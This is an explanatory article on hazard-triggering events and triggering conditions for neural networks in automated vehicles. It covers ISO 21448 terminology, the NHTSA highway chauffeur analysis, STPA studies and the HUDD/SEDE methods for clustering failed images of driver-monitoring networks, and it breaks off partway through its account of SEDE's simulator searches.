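# Hazard-triggering events: the conditions that make neural networks fail in safety-critical systems, and their use in risk assessment

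## What a hazard-triggering event is

A hazard-triggering event is a circumstance in which a deep neural network (DNN) gives a wrong output that can lead to harm. A DNN is a many-layered model that learns its behaviour from data. Road vehicles use DNNs to interpret camera images and point clouds from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. When a network fails in testing, engineers can list the images it got wrong, but they cannot tell from that list how often the network will fail on the road or how to prevent the failures. So they look for what the images have in common, such as rain, low light or a face half in shadow. Engineers can estimate how often drivers meet these circumstances, whereas the exact same image hardly ever recurs.

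*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what its simulator-based search can find. In the example, a network uses a camera to estimate where the driver is looking, and it misjudges the gaze when the driver's head turns beyond 60 degrees and the light also falls from an angle above 45 degrees. Both eyes are then barely visible and in shadow.

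A single failed image is one input, such as a head at 63 degrees with the light at 50. A hazard-triggering event is the general condition that makes the network fail, and it also covers images that nobody has taken yet. Fahmy and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the network may get one image wrong with the head at 43 degrees, but engineers want to know that it fails beyond 40. The image and the event are both distinct from the network's weakness, which is its inability to read a gaze from barely visible eyes. The network has this weakness even when the driver never looks sideways.

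Suppose a car with Level 2 automation, which steers and controls its own speed while the driver must supervise, follows a wrong path on a highway. Following the wrong path is the hazardous behaviour, the potential for a collision is the hazard, and any resulting injury is the harm. The gaze network's error prevents the car from noticing that the driver has stopped watching, so the car gives no warning and nobody corrects the steering. The wrong path itself has a separate cause. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), describes nearly this case in its standard ISO 21448. In that case, harm occurs only if one condition disrupts the sensing behind the steering, another disrupts the driver camera, and the driver is inattentive.

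### Failing without a fault

The older safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults. Its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a part or system fail, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. A glitch in a switch and a mistake in the software are both faults.

In that vocabulary, the gaze network has not failed, because the camera works and the processor computes the function that training produced. ISO would call the wrong gaze angle an error, meaning a gap between a computed value and the true one. According to a note to the definition, either a fault or unforeseen operating conditions can cause an error. People who test DNNs use "failure" more broadly. For Fahmy and colleagues, a network that sorts images into classes fails when it picks the wrong class, and a network that estimates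 a number fails when its estimate misses the true value by more than a threshold that a domain expert sets. The number of DNN failures counted therefore depends partly on the expert's choice of threshold.

DNNs need their own kind of analysis because nobody writes their behaviour down as rules. An engineer can check an ordinary braking program line by line against a requirement such as "brake if the gap falls below this distance", but a DNN has no line of code that defines what a shadowed eye looks like. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs fit the examples. The same parameters give right answers on well-lit faces and wrong ones on shadowed faces, so there is no broken part to replace or coding error to correct.

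In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) adopt a definition of a DNN insufficiency as a property of a trained model that harms its use in safety-relevant systems and is inherent to the technology. They trace such limitations to two sources. The first is biased data, poor labels or too little training, which better data can often fix. The second is the architecture itself, such as its lack of causal reasoning, and these limitations are harder to remove. The gaze example could belong to either group. More images of turned heads might help, but if the eyes are barely visible in the image, there may be little for any network to learn from.

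ISO 21448 covers this subject under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that has no fault but is wrongly specified or not capable enough. According to the standard's introduction, ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make the system deviate from it. ISO 21448 deals with functions that can be dangerous even when everything works as built, for instance because they cannot perceive their surroundings correctly or cope badly with variation in the sensor input. ISO adds that these causes matter particularly for machine learning, and explicitly assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cyberattacks.

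ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault, but it separates the two because they require different measures. Pavlitska and colleagues deliberately apply the hazard analysis of ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, to DNN limitations. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) keeps the distinction. It extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. ISO listed the specification for revision in February 2026.

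### From condition to harm

ISO 21448:2022 contains a cause-and-effect model that links a condition on the road to an injury. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) explains the model using the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle, which the table follows.

| Step | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A specific condition of the scenario that sets off the system's reaction | A stopped vehicle with an unusual appearance, in bad weather |
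| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability | The object detector misses too many obstacles |
| Output insufficiency | The wrong output of one element of the system | The detector reports no vehicle ahead |
| Hazardous behaviour | Behaviour of the whole vehicle that can create a hazard | The car does not brake |
| Hazardous event | Hazardous behaviour in a scenario where it can lead to harm | The car does not brake and the stopped vehicle is in its lane |
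| Harm | Injury to people | The car hits the stopped vehicle and someone is hurt |

Hazardous behaviour requires both a triggering condition, such as bad weather, and a functional insufficiency, such as a detector's inability to cope with that weather. Even a weak detector does no harm on a clear, empty road. The hazard, in this case the potential to hit an object, arises from the hazardous behaviour. It does not always lead to harm, because the driver may still brake or the vehicle in front may pull away.

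A functional insufficiency can be an insufficiency of specification, meaning the written description of what the system should do is wrong or incomplete. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because the specification leaves it out. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives a fuller example, in which an automated car passes parked vehicles. Its specification does not mention areas hidden by the parked vehicles, so the car cannot correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in the hidden area. The repair starts with the specification. If machine-learning models handle perception and decisions, the training data must also include labelled hidden areas.

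The other kind is a performance insufficiency, a limit of technical capability such as a sensor's short range or a lack of computing power. Both kinds occur in single elements and in the vehicle as a whole. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's braking example, an instruction to brake too gently is a vehicle-level insufficiency of specification. A detection range too short for the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving function is designed to work, is an insufficiency of specification in one element, while a low detection rate is a performance insufficiency in one element. The two kinds are harder to separate in a DNN because the training data partly specify what the network should do. If the training data for the gaze network included no shadowed faces, an engineer could blame the dataset requirements or the network's capability, and the choice affects who has to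 fix it.

The output insufficiency matters in the model because a car rarely relies on one element alone. ISO calls an element's functional insufficiency single-point if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and multiple-point if it does so only in combination with insufficiencies in other elements. For example, a camera network that misses a stopped vehicle is less dangerous if a radar still detects it.

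The danger also depends on how long an error lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that one missed detection may interrupt braking for a moment, and harder braking afterwards can make up for it. A long run of misses as the car closes in may leave no room to recover. They criticise ISO 21448 for having no concept of such error sequences. The criticism also applies to how engineers interpret test results, because counting failed images gives every frame equal weight, while the danger may come from a condition that lasts several seconds.

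They also separate conditions by what each one affects. The colour of an obstacle changes the camera image but not the consequences of hitting it. Road friction affects only what happens if the car fails to brake. The presence of the obstacle affects both the image and the consequences. Only a condition that affects the system's inputs can be a triggering condition, so low friction can make a crash worse but cannot trigger a camera network's error.

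Some driver misuse counts as a triggering condition, and some does not. Switching on a highway function in a town, where the car then ignores a stop sign, is what ISO calls direct misuse, and it is a potential triggering condition. Falling asleep while supervising a Level 2 system is indirect misuse. It doesn't cause a steering error, but it leaves the driver unable to correct one. The model therefore has a parallel branch, in which a condition activates an insufficiency that leaves the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, the misuse. The gaze network belongs on that branch.

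### Why "event" became "condition"

The 2022 standard replaced a preliminary document, the publicly available specification ISO/PAS 21448. That document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), used the term "triggering event", and its definition already began with "specific conditions of a driving scenario". But the same list of terms defined an event as an occurrence at a certain place and a particular point in time, such as a falling tree or a traffic light turning green. The term therefore did not fit its own definition, because conditions such as low light, steady rain or a head that stays turned are not occurrences at a point in time.

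In 2022 ISO kept the short definition of an event but dropped the reference to place, and renamed "triggering event" to "triggering condition". The idea changed less than the name, but became more exact. The clause on finding triggering events now covers functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and a note explains that the condition activates the insufficiency. Another note allows for several conditions that build up gradually. ISO also clarified a shared example in which an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The 2019 version describes the mistake and the braking without identifying the trigger, while the 2022 version identifies it as the circumstance that led to the mistake and places the insufficiency in the braking system.

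Fahmy and colleagues cite the 2019 specification, and their term "hazard-triggering event" keeps the older word "event" for what is really a condition. They also call these events the root causes of DNN failures, which is disputable because in ISO's model the condition has no effect without the insufficiency. Engineers find hazard-triggering events by searching the network's wrong outputs, whereas a triggering condition must contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle or to undetected misuse. Until someone establishes that link, ISO's term is "potential triggering condition", which is strictly the right term for much of what engineers find in a set of failed images.

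Recent work uses the newer term, though not always in ISO's exact sense. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) lists occlusion, clutter and a narrow passage as triggering conditions, and gives a formal test for them in simulation. A scenario counts as a triggering condition if g(AS(t)) < 0 at any time t during the run, where AS is the autonomous system and a negative value of g means it has violated a safety constraint. This test applies to the whole scenario, whereas ISO defines a triggering condition as one specific condition within it. Because a failed run doesn't show which condition caused the failure, the framework uses text descriptions written by language models to determine whether it was, for example, the clutter or the narrow passage.

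### Risk and the words for its parts

ISO defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. FAME's *Severity* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of automated mobility, gives the ISO 26262 definition of severity as an estimate of how badly one or more people could be hurt in a potentially hazardous event. Exposure means being in a situation that can be hazardous if the failure in question happens at the same time. Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. ISO includes the driver, passengers and people near the vehicle in this group.

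In the highway example, severity depends on the car's speed and on what it might hit. Exposure depends on how much of the driving takes place where a wrong path leads into something, such as a lane of other traffic. Controllability is the chance that the driver looks up and takes the wheel. The gaze network's error lowers this chance because the driver doesn't get a warning.

Some authors use "exposure" for a different quantity. Fahmy and colleagues write that engineers can estimate the probability of exposure by asking how likely it is that a shadow partly covers the driver's face while the head is turned. This probability describes how often the triggering condition arises, so "occurrence" is a clearer word for it. The two quantities can differ completely, since a driver may spend an hour in dense traffic without any shadow, or sit in a parked car with a turned and shadowed face.

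ISO 26262 uses severity, exposure and controllability to assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which sets how rigorous development and checking must be (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). Pavlitska and colleagues rate DNN limitations this way. They judge a network that reports false obstacles to be partly controllable, since the driver may be able to regain control. They judge a network that responds too slowly to be the worst case, since no driver could override it in time. But they give a single rating to failure to detect objects in unseen conditions. That rating would cover fog, glare and an overturned truck, so an engineer can't use it to decide which to address first.

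Under ISO 21448, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe it, engineers must search for the conditions that trigger a hazard if its severity and controllability ratings are above the lowest classes, S0 and C0. Otherwise they may treat the risk as reasonable. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable in a certain context by the moral concepts of their society.

To apply that judgement, engineers set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that counts as not unreasonable, such as one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. They then choose a validation target, such as Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour, to support the argument that the vehicle meets the criterion. ISO gives no figures for X and Y in these examples, so the manufacturer has to choose the numbers and defend them.

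## A highway driving system analysed under ISO/PAS 21448

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which applies ISO 21448 to a trajectory planner, the software that chooses a car's path, notes that few case studies of this kind of analysis are available. A long and detailed one is *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It applies the 2019 specification, ISO/PAS 21448, to a "highway chauffeur", a system that drives on the highway without constant supervision.

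Becker and colleagues analysed a whole system on paper, without running simulations or testing a neural network. The system is a generic design rather than a particular manufacturer's. They present the results as examples of what such an analysis can find, and warn that a company would still have to analyse its own system.

### The system, its hazards and its triggering events

The highway chauffeur has Level 3 automation, so the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the system signals. Becker and colleagues cite an estimate that this takes 10 to 15 seconds. Their system drives at up to 80 miles per hour on divided highways with clear lane markings. It keeps the car centred in its lane and changes lanes, but does not handle on-ramps or exits. It has a camera behind the windscreen, radars around the body, satellite positioning and maps. Nine algorithms turn these inputs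 into a path. One finds the lane lines, for example, and another tracks nearby vehicles. If the lane lines disappear, the system can follow the vehicle ahead or use landmarks until the lines return or the driver takes over.

The 2019 specification covered only Levels 1 and 2, at which the driver is supposed to be watching. Becker and colleagues therefore had to decide for themselves how much help to expect from the driver of a Level 3 system. They assumed that the driver would not react in time. ISO extended the scope to all levels in 2022.

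Becker and colleagues used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find the hazards. STPA models a system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback, and looks for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation. The system's commands were to adjust the car's position, change lanes and ask the driver to take over. The analysis also covered the driver's own actions, such as braking or switching the system off. It identified four hazards: the car may leave its lane or the road, change lanes into an occupied space, fail to complete a lane change and straddle two lanes, or interfere with a more important system such as emergency braking.

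They then searched for triggering events by working out what could exceed the known limits of each sensor and algorithm. They also started from the surroundings, with a list of 210 variables such as road type, weather and the behaviour of other drivers. Many of these came from the coding manuals of the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, the US database of fatal crashes. The manuals include swaying trailers and pedestrians without lights, which an engineer might not have thought of. But the database reflects decades of mostly human driving, so it is a poor guide to conditions that impair only a camera or a radar.

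The search produced 59 triggering events that involve limits of the system and 22 that involve the driver or the controls. Becker and colleagues proposed 126 measures in response. The table lists five of the 59 events, each with a measure that addresses it.

| Triggering event | Weakness | Possible hazard | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead swerves where lane lines are unclear | The tracking algorithm treats that vehicle's path as the lane | Leaving the lane | Compare this path with the car's model of the road, and hand over to the driver if they disagree |
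| Skid marks or traces of old lines | The lane algorithm mistakes them for lane lines | Leaving the lane, or a faulty lane change | Set a limit on false detections |
| A motorcycle in the next lane | The radar may miss thin vehicles | Changing lanes into the motorcycle | Require detection of motorcycles, mopeds and bicycles |
| Black ice or a crosswind | The camera cannot detect it | Leaving the lane, or an incomplete lane change | Monitor the difference between the planned path and the actual one |
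| A trailer attached to the car | The software has the wrong dimensions for the car | Changing lanes into an occupied space, or an incomplete lane change | Prevent activation when the system detects a trailer |

Some of the measures are more concrete than others. Monitoring the planned path against the actual one is a design idea that an engineer could build. Requiring the radar to detect motorcycles only restates the problem as a requirement. Most numerical limits, such as the minimum light in which the lane algorithm must work, are left for the manufacturer to set.

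In the terms of the 2022 standard, the first column of the table contains triggering conditions and the second contains functional insufficiencies. The study's list mixes the two. Some entries describe a circumstance, such as the swerving vehicle, but others only say that an algorithm may make an error, such as misplacing the car within its lane. An engineer can estimate how often vehicles swerve on a stretch of highway, but has nothing to count when an entry names no circumstance. For example, one of the 22 driver-related events is that the monitoring system may misjudge the driver's attention. This entry doesn't say when the error occurs, whereas Fahmy and colleagues' gaze example gives the head angle and light angle at which it does.

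Even entries that name a circumstance can be too vague to count. One is that the camera may miss lane markings with low contrast or poor quality. Becker and colleagues show how to split this into narrower events, such as a change from asphalt to concrete or short markings at roadworks. The 2019 specification did not settle how narrow an event should be, and its examples ranged from "special road conditions" that cause radar echoes to heavy woollen coats that affect ultrasonic sensors. Narrow events are easier to test and count, but the number of possible events is almost endless.

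### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Area 1 contains known scenarios that are not hazardous, area 2 contains known hazardous ones, and area 3 contains hazardous ones that nobody has identified yet. Area 4 contains unknown scenarios that the system would handle safely, and Becker and colleagues note that engineers do not have to look for these.

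A swerving lead vehicle belongs to area 3 until someone thinks of it. It moves to area 2 when an analyst writes it down, and to area 1 when engineers have changed the system and demonstrated that the change works. Industry experts interviewed by Becker and colleagues agreed that area 3 will probably never be empty. Whatever stays there adds to the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the measures. The experts described road testing as a matter of chance, since a test car may not meet a given combination of conditions. But once a car has met one, engineers can simulate many variations of it.

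### One event through the clauses of ISO 21448:2022

The swerving lead vehicle can also illustrate how the 2022 standard organises the work. Becker and colleagues stopped after proposing a measure for this event, and a manufacturer would have to carry out the remaining steps.

Clause 6 covers hazards and acceptance criteria. The hazard is leaving the lane, after which the car could sideswipe another vehicle on a multi-lane highway or hit a person at the roadside. Because people could be hurt and the inattentive driver could not easily prevent it, the manufacturer needs an acceptance criterion. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) lists several rationales that the standard accepts, including that the new system must be at least as good overall as what already exists and that the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable.

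Under Clause 7, engineers identify the insufficiency and its triggering conditions. The system follows the vehicle ahead only when the lane lines are unclear, so two conditions must coincide: unclear lines and a vehicle ahead that leaves its lane. The insufficiency is arguably one of specification, because the fallback assumes that the driver ahead stays in lane. If that driver left the road, even a perfect tracker would follow. Engineers must then estimate whether the system's response is acceptable. Putze and colleagues report that a response is acceptable when the residual risk is below the acceptance criterion and no known scenario exposes particular road users to unreasonable risk.

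Clause 8 covers modifications, which can improve the system, restrict its use, hand control to the driver or address misuse. For the swerving vehicle, Becker and colleagues propose comparing the lane inferred from its path with the lane in the car's model of the road. If the two differ by more than a set distance for more than a set time, the driver must take over. They also propose preventing the system from operating on roads without lane markings, adequate landmarks or a reliable vehicle to follow.

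The two sources in the comparison could be wrong at the same time, because the study also lists an event in which the road model gets the lane wrong when markings or landmarks are unclear. Handing over control also takes time. At 80 miles per hour the car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds, and it has to stay in a poorly marked lane after rejecting the path of the vehicle ahead. The manufacturer would have to analyse this new situation too. Clause 8 allows for this repeated analysis, since it includes updating the specification with which the process began.

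Under Clause 9, the manufacturer plans the testing, sets validation targets and justifies the amount of effort. An annex gives a formula for deriving a target from an acceptance criterion. Clause 10 covers known scenarios, with separate checks of sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system. In the swerving-vehicle scenario, a sensing test might check whether the camera system detects that the lane lines are too faint to use. A test of the whole car might have another vehicle drift out of a lane with worn markings at various speeds.

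Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, for which nobody can write a test in advance. A long road test might encounter a vehicle correctly following a diversion that is missing from the car's road model. The new comparison would then reject a good path and trigger an unnecessary takeover request. Clause 12 requires an overall evaluation and a recommendation on release. ISO added Clause 13 in 2022 to cover the period after customers start using the function. It includes topics to observe in the field and a process for resolving problems, so the manufacturer could look for lane departures behind erratic vehicles and reopen the analysis if these departures prove common.

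### What the standard does not demand

ISO 26262 rates severity, exposure and controllability on graded scales. The first risk evaluation in ISO 21448 omits exposure and considers only whether severity or controllability is zero. If either is zero, the manufacturer must document the evidence. Otherwise the hazardous event stays in the process, however rare the situation is.

In the NHTSA study, Becker and colleagues combined their four hazards with different road situations and obtained 20 hazardous events. All 20 had non-zero severity and controllability ratings, so the evaluation did not distinguish between them. Leaving the lane on an ordinary multi-lane highway ranks the same as leaving a reversible lane, whose direction of traffic changes with the time of day. The evaluation does not account for how much more driving takes place on ordinary lanes.

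Putze and colleagues accept that a qualitative evaluation is reasonable at the concept stage, but object that the standard gives no general reason for omitting exposure or for treating the other factors as binary. They say that such a large change needs a rationale, and that the approach could count as a step backwards from ISO 26262. They also find the zero ratings for controllability and severity inconsistent. A controllability rating of zero means that people can control the situation in general, which leaves room for occasional harm, whereas a severity rating of zero means no harm at all. Since a hazard is by definition a potential source of harm, no hazard could strictly have zero severity. They suggest redefining zero severity as "no harm in general".

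There are plausible reasons to leave exposure out of the first evaluation. A rare situation can still kill someone, and early in development engineers may not know how often a network will meet the conditions in which it fails. If they underestimate exposure, they could drop a serious hazard from the analysis before anyone has tested the network. The standard also lets them consider exposure later, in Clause 9, when they decide how much validation is necessary. However, the complaint that ISO should have explained its choice still stands.

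The standard does not require numbers later on either. According to Putze and colleagues, Clauses 6, 7 and 9 allow a purely qualitative assessment of every risk, and their binding "shall" statements appear only in short and rather abstract lists of objectives. Civil aviation is stricter and requires the rate of a failure condition with catastrophic effects to be below one in a billion per hour. A car manufacturer that chooses a qualitative criterion can list many triggering conditions without estimating how often any of them arises. A numerical limit on the probability of harm would require it to estimate those frequencies and the other quantities that lead to harm.

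The standard's vocabulary also makes calculation harder. Putze and colleagues point out that it uses "hazardous behaviour" to define hazards, triggering conditions and insufficiencies, but never defines the term itself. Defining it by its causes or effects would be circular. They propose starting from harm and defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard. "Occurrence", the probability of meeting a triggering condition, is missing from the definitions and appears only in a note to Clause 6 and a figure. The standard also takes its definition of exposure from ISO 26262, which ties exposure to a failure mode, although the system in question has no fault.

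### Searching before anything has failed

STPA can begin while the car is still a concept, unlike a search through failed images, which needs a trained network and a set of failures. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) tested how well STPA finds triggering conditions for a Level 4 vehicle, which drives itself without relying on a person as a fallback.

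The analysts chose one hazard, getting too close to a pedestrian. The car could cause it in two ways, by failing to stop for someone in its lane or by swerving out of the lane towards someone nearby. The analysts then drew the control structure, from sensors through controllers to brakes and steering. For each command, they asked what would happen if a controller failed to send it, sent it wrongly, sent it too early or too late, or sent it for too long or too short a time. They identified 14 unsafe commands and set aside two that involved a remote human operator.

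They derived 103 causal scenarios from the other 12. In one, the car misjudges its own movement, so the motion controller sends no brake command and the car hits the pedestrian. They kept 55 scenarios as relevant to SOTIF. The rest mainly involved faults in control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers. Finally, they looked for conditions in the surroundings that could explain the 55 scenarios and named the insufficiencies that linked the conditions to the scenarios. For instance, a low sun can dazzle the sensors, and if the perception system is not robust enough against glare, the car reacts too late.

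Graubohm and colleagues identified 18 triggering conditions. Some apply to more than 40 of the scenarios, and some scenarios have up to 14 possible conditions. A low sun or a dirty vehicle can therefore affect many points in the system at once, and a list organised by sensor, like the one in the NHTSA study, can hide this. The number 18 means little, because they chose broad categories that were enough to try out the method. For example, they used "rainfall" where ISO's annex distinguishes several kinds of precipitation.

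The method can miss any hazard that its users leave out at the start. If the analysts had forgotten that the car might swerve, they would have found no unsafe commands, scenarios or conditions for swerving. Graubohm and colleagues stress that STPA needs a list of hazards to begin with and contributes little to finding them. They criticise several publications, including the NHTSA study, for suggesting otherwise. This methodological criticism is fair, but it does not show that the four hazards are wrong. An earlier analysis of lane centring under ISO 26262 had identified two of them: leaving the lane and interfering with a more important system.

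Researchers also disagree about how systematic STPA is. Zhu and colleagues object that the method gives so little guidance that it becomes random brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues, who report this objection, disagree because each step ties the search to a specific command and a specific hazard. But they concede that nobody has a good way to check how thorough an analysis has been or whether the method scales to a complete vehicle. STPA also cannot determine a particular network's limits. An analyst can write down "low sun" without knowing whether the network fails when the sun is 5 degrees above the horizon or 20.

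Simulation can test such limits directly. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, from October 2026, describes a program that uses language models to create scenarios. One model writes obstacle layouts, a different model criticises them, and the first revises them. A simulator then runs each layout 50 times. If the system under test succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or reaches less than three-quarters of its targets on average, the program requests similar layouts. Otherwise it requests something new.

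The system under test was a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander compared their framework with two methods of placing objects at random, using 512 scenarios for each method. The robot had fewer successful runs and more collisions in the layouts produced by the language models. In one of the hardest layouts, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, the robot had 89 collisions in 50 runs and ran out of time in 15 of those runs.

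This search covered a narrower range of layouts than random placement. The models tended to put obstacles along eight main directions and usually placed the largest permitted number, so they produced fewer sparse layouts, which might also make the robot fail. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the framework alongside random generation. Some layouts contained more than the permitted 10 obstacles, and a failure in one of those does not show that the robot fails within its intended conditions.

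The experiment was also much simpler than real driving, with stationary obstacles and no variation in weather or lighting. A simulator can reveal only the conditions it models, so it cannot show that rain blinds a lidar unless someone has programmed that effect. STPA has an advantage here because an analyst can consider rain without simulating it. Both methods identify conditions but do not estimate how often a car will encounter them.

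### Rules around the standard

According to Hodge and colleagues, engineers following ISO/PAS 8800:2024, the specification for AI in road vehicles, must generate artificial edge cases to find gaps in the data and the model and to establish how far the model generalises. The specification leaves the choice of method to them.

Such tests may reveal that an AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space, the range of inputs it can receive. A lane detector might be reliable on fresh paint but not on worn paint. One remedy in Clause 8 of ISO 21448 is to restrict the function to the part where it works. Becker and colleagues point out that drivers may not know or understand such restrictions, so the system has to detect when it is outside its limits. A collection of failed images does not define the lane detector's limit in terms the car can measure, so someone must first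 do that, for example by using the contrast between the paint and the road.

In countries that apply UN Regulation 157, manufacturers need approval for automated lane keeping systems before selling cars with them. The regulation first covered speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, and later versions allow lane changes and speeds up to 130 kilometres per hour. Putze and colleagues quote its requirement that auditors and assessors be competent in ISO 21448, which does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to follow the standard. German law goes further by requiring a safety assessment that reflects the state of the art, and it accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient. Mercedes-Benz received approval for its Level 3 Drive Pilot on German roads in 2022.

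The NHTSA study has no such legal force, and Becker and colleagues state that their measures are not the agency's requirements. One of the two manoeuvres they analysed now has its own test standard. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026) sets requirements and test procedures for lane changes that a Level 3 system makes at its own discretion on motorways. A catalogue entry lists the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as published and shows no revision.

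## A driver-monitoring camera: from failed images to a stated condition

Fahmy and colleagues' method, SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs), starts from real photographs that a network got wrong and ends with a condition stated in numbers, such as a range of head angles. They developed it with IEE, a Luxembourg company that makes sensors for car interiors and is working on cameras that detect whether a driver is drowsy or looking away. IEE employs one of the four authors and helped fund the research.

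SEDE builds on HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs), which sorts failed images into groups but leaves engineers to work out what the images in each group have in common. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduced HUDD and tested it on six networks.

### Looking through failed images by eye

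Engineers usually look through the failed images manually for common features, which takes a long time. In the HUDD study, a network that sorts the direction of a driver's gaze into eight classes misclassified 5,371 of 132,630 test images. At ten seconds per image, an engineer would need about 15 hours just to look at each failure once.

An engineer in a hurry could overlook rare conditions in such a large set. The simulator that generated the gaze images sampled the head angle evenly between two extremes, so very few images showed a head turned all the way to one side. In that position one eye is barely visible, and the network may misjudge the gaze. These images were too few to have much effect on the network's overall accuracy, which was almost 96%.

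Combined conditions are even harder to identify. Fahmy and colleagues give the example of failures that depend on both a face turned to the left and a specific angle of the light. The turned face is obvious in every image, so the engineer may report it as the cause and overlook the light. Any estimate of how often the condition arises would then be too high, because it would count turned faces in every kind of light.

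Heatmaps help a little by colouring the parts of each image that most influenced the network's output, such as the pupil and part of the eyelid. But each image has its own heatmap, so the engineer still has thousands of pictures to compare.

### Grouping failures by how the network processed them

HUDD compares heatmaps automatically, and it uses heatmaps of the network's internal layers instead of the image itself. These layers can filter out irrelevant details such as the background. HUDD obtains the heatmaps with a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and works backwards. Each neuron receives a share of the relevance of the neurons it feeds into:

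R_i = Σ_l (z_il / Σ_h z_hl) × R_l

R_l is the relevance of neuron l in the later layer, and z_il is neuron i's contribution to neuron l. In a simple layer, this contribution is neuron i's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, ignoring negative weights. If neuron i supplied 30% of the contributions to neuron l, it receives 30% of neuron l's relevance.

The heatmap of a layer is a table with one relevance score per neuron. HUDD rescales the scores and measures how far apart two images, a and b, are:

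heatmap distance(a, b) = √ Σ (a_mn − b_mn)²

The sum runs over all rows m and columns n of the two tables. The algorithm starts with each failed image in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose combination adds the least variation. It then chooses the number of groups beyond which further splitting would barely make them tighter. It does this for every layer and keeps the result from the layer with the tightest groups.

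These groups are called root cause clusters, on the assumption that the network fails for the same reason on images it processes similarly. It is disputable, though, whether a condition in the image is the root cause. HUDD produced between 14 and 71 clusters per network. It produced 16 for the gaze network, so an engineer who inspects five images per cluster looks at 80 images instead of 5,371. For a network that locates points on a face, the engineer would still have to inspect almost 23% of the failed images.

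To test whether the clusters made sense, Fahmy and colleagues listed values at which they expected failures, such as a head turned fully to one side or a gaze on the border between two classes. About 87% of the clusters for gaze gathered around one of these values, as did 57% for a network that detects closed eyes and 88% for head pose. The two remaining head-pose clusters showed faces with visible white teeth, a feature absent from the training images. The clustering therefore revealed a plausible cause of failure that the experts had not anticipated.

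Someone still has to look at a cluster and recognise what its images share. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, tested this with 19 doctoral students, using clusters from a related method. The students correctly identified the common feature in 89% of cases with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen. The differences were not statistically significant, but the students did no better with more images.

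This test was easier than an engineer's real task because the students chose from a list of possible answers and did not have to think of the condition themselves. Each answer described a single feature, such as a face turned to one side, and none mentioned lighting. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether people notice that a failure needs two conditions at once.

### Three searches with a simulator

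SEDE uses a simulator because a simulated image, unlike a photograph, comes with exact values for parameters such as head angle and lamp position. IEE already had two suitable simulators, since it trains its networks on simulated faces, fine-tunes them on photographs and then tests them on other photographs. The simpler one, IEE-Faces, has 13 parameters and takes 20 seconds to generate an image. IEE-Humans is more realistic, with 23 parameters that include age, eye colour and freckles, and takes 100 seconds per image.

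The first problem is to find simulator settings that reproduce whatever the photographs in a cluster have in common. SEDE feeds each simulated image to the network, computes its heatmap and measures how far it lies from the cluster:

cluster distance(C, i) = heatmap distance(i, medoid of C) / radius of C

The medoid is the photograph with the smallest average distance to the others in cluster C. The radius is the distance from the medoid to the farthest photograph in the cluster. The score of a simulated image i is its distance from the medoid divided by the radius, and the image belongs to the cluster if the score is 1 or less. For example, if the radius is 0.10, an image at a distance of 0.07 scores 0.7 and belongs, but an image at 0.12 scores 1.2 and does not. The network has to process the simulated face in a similar way to the photographs, but the face does not have to look like the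 person in them.

SEDE then runs three genetic searches for each cluster. A genetic search starts with random solutions, in this case simulator settings, and improves them over many rounds by combining the better ones and making random changes. Each search works with 25 images at a time for 100 rounds.

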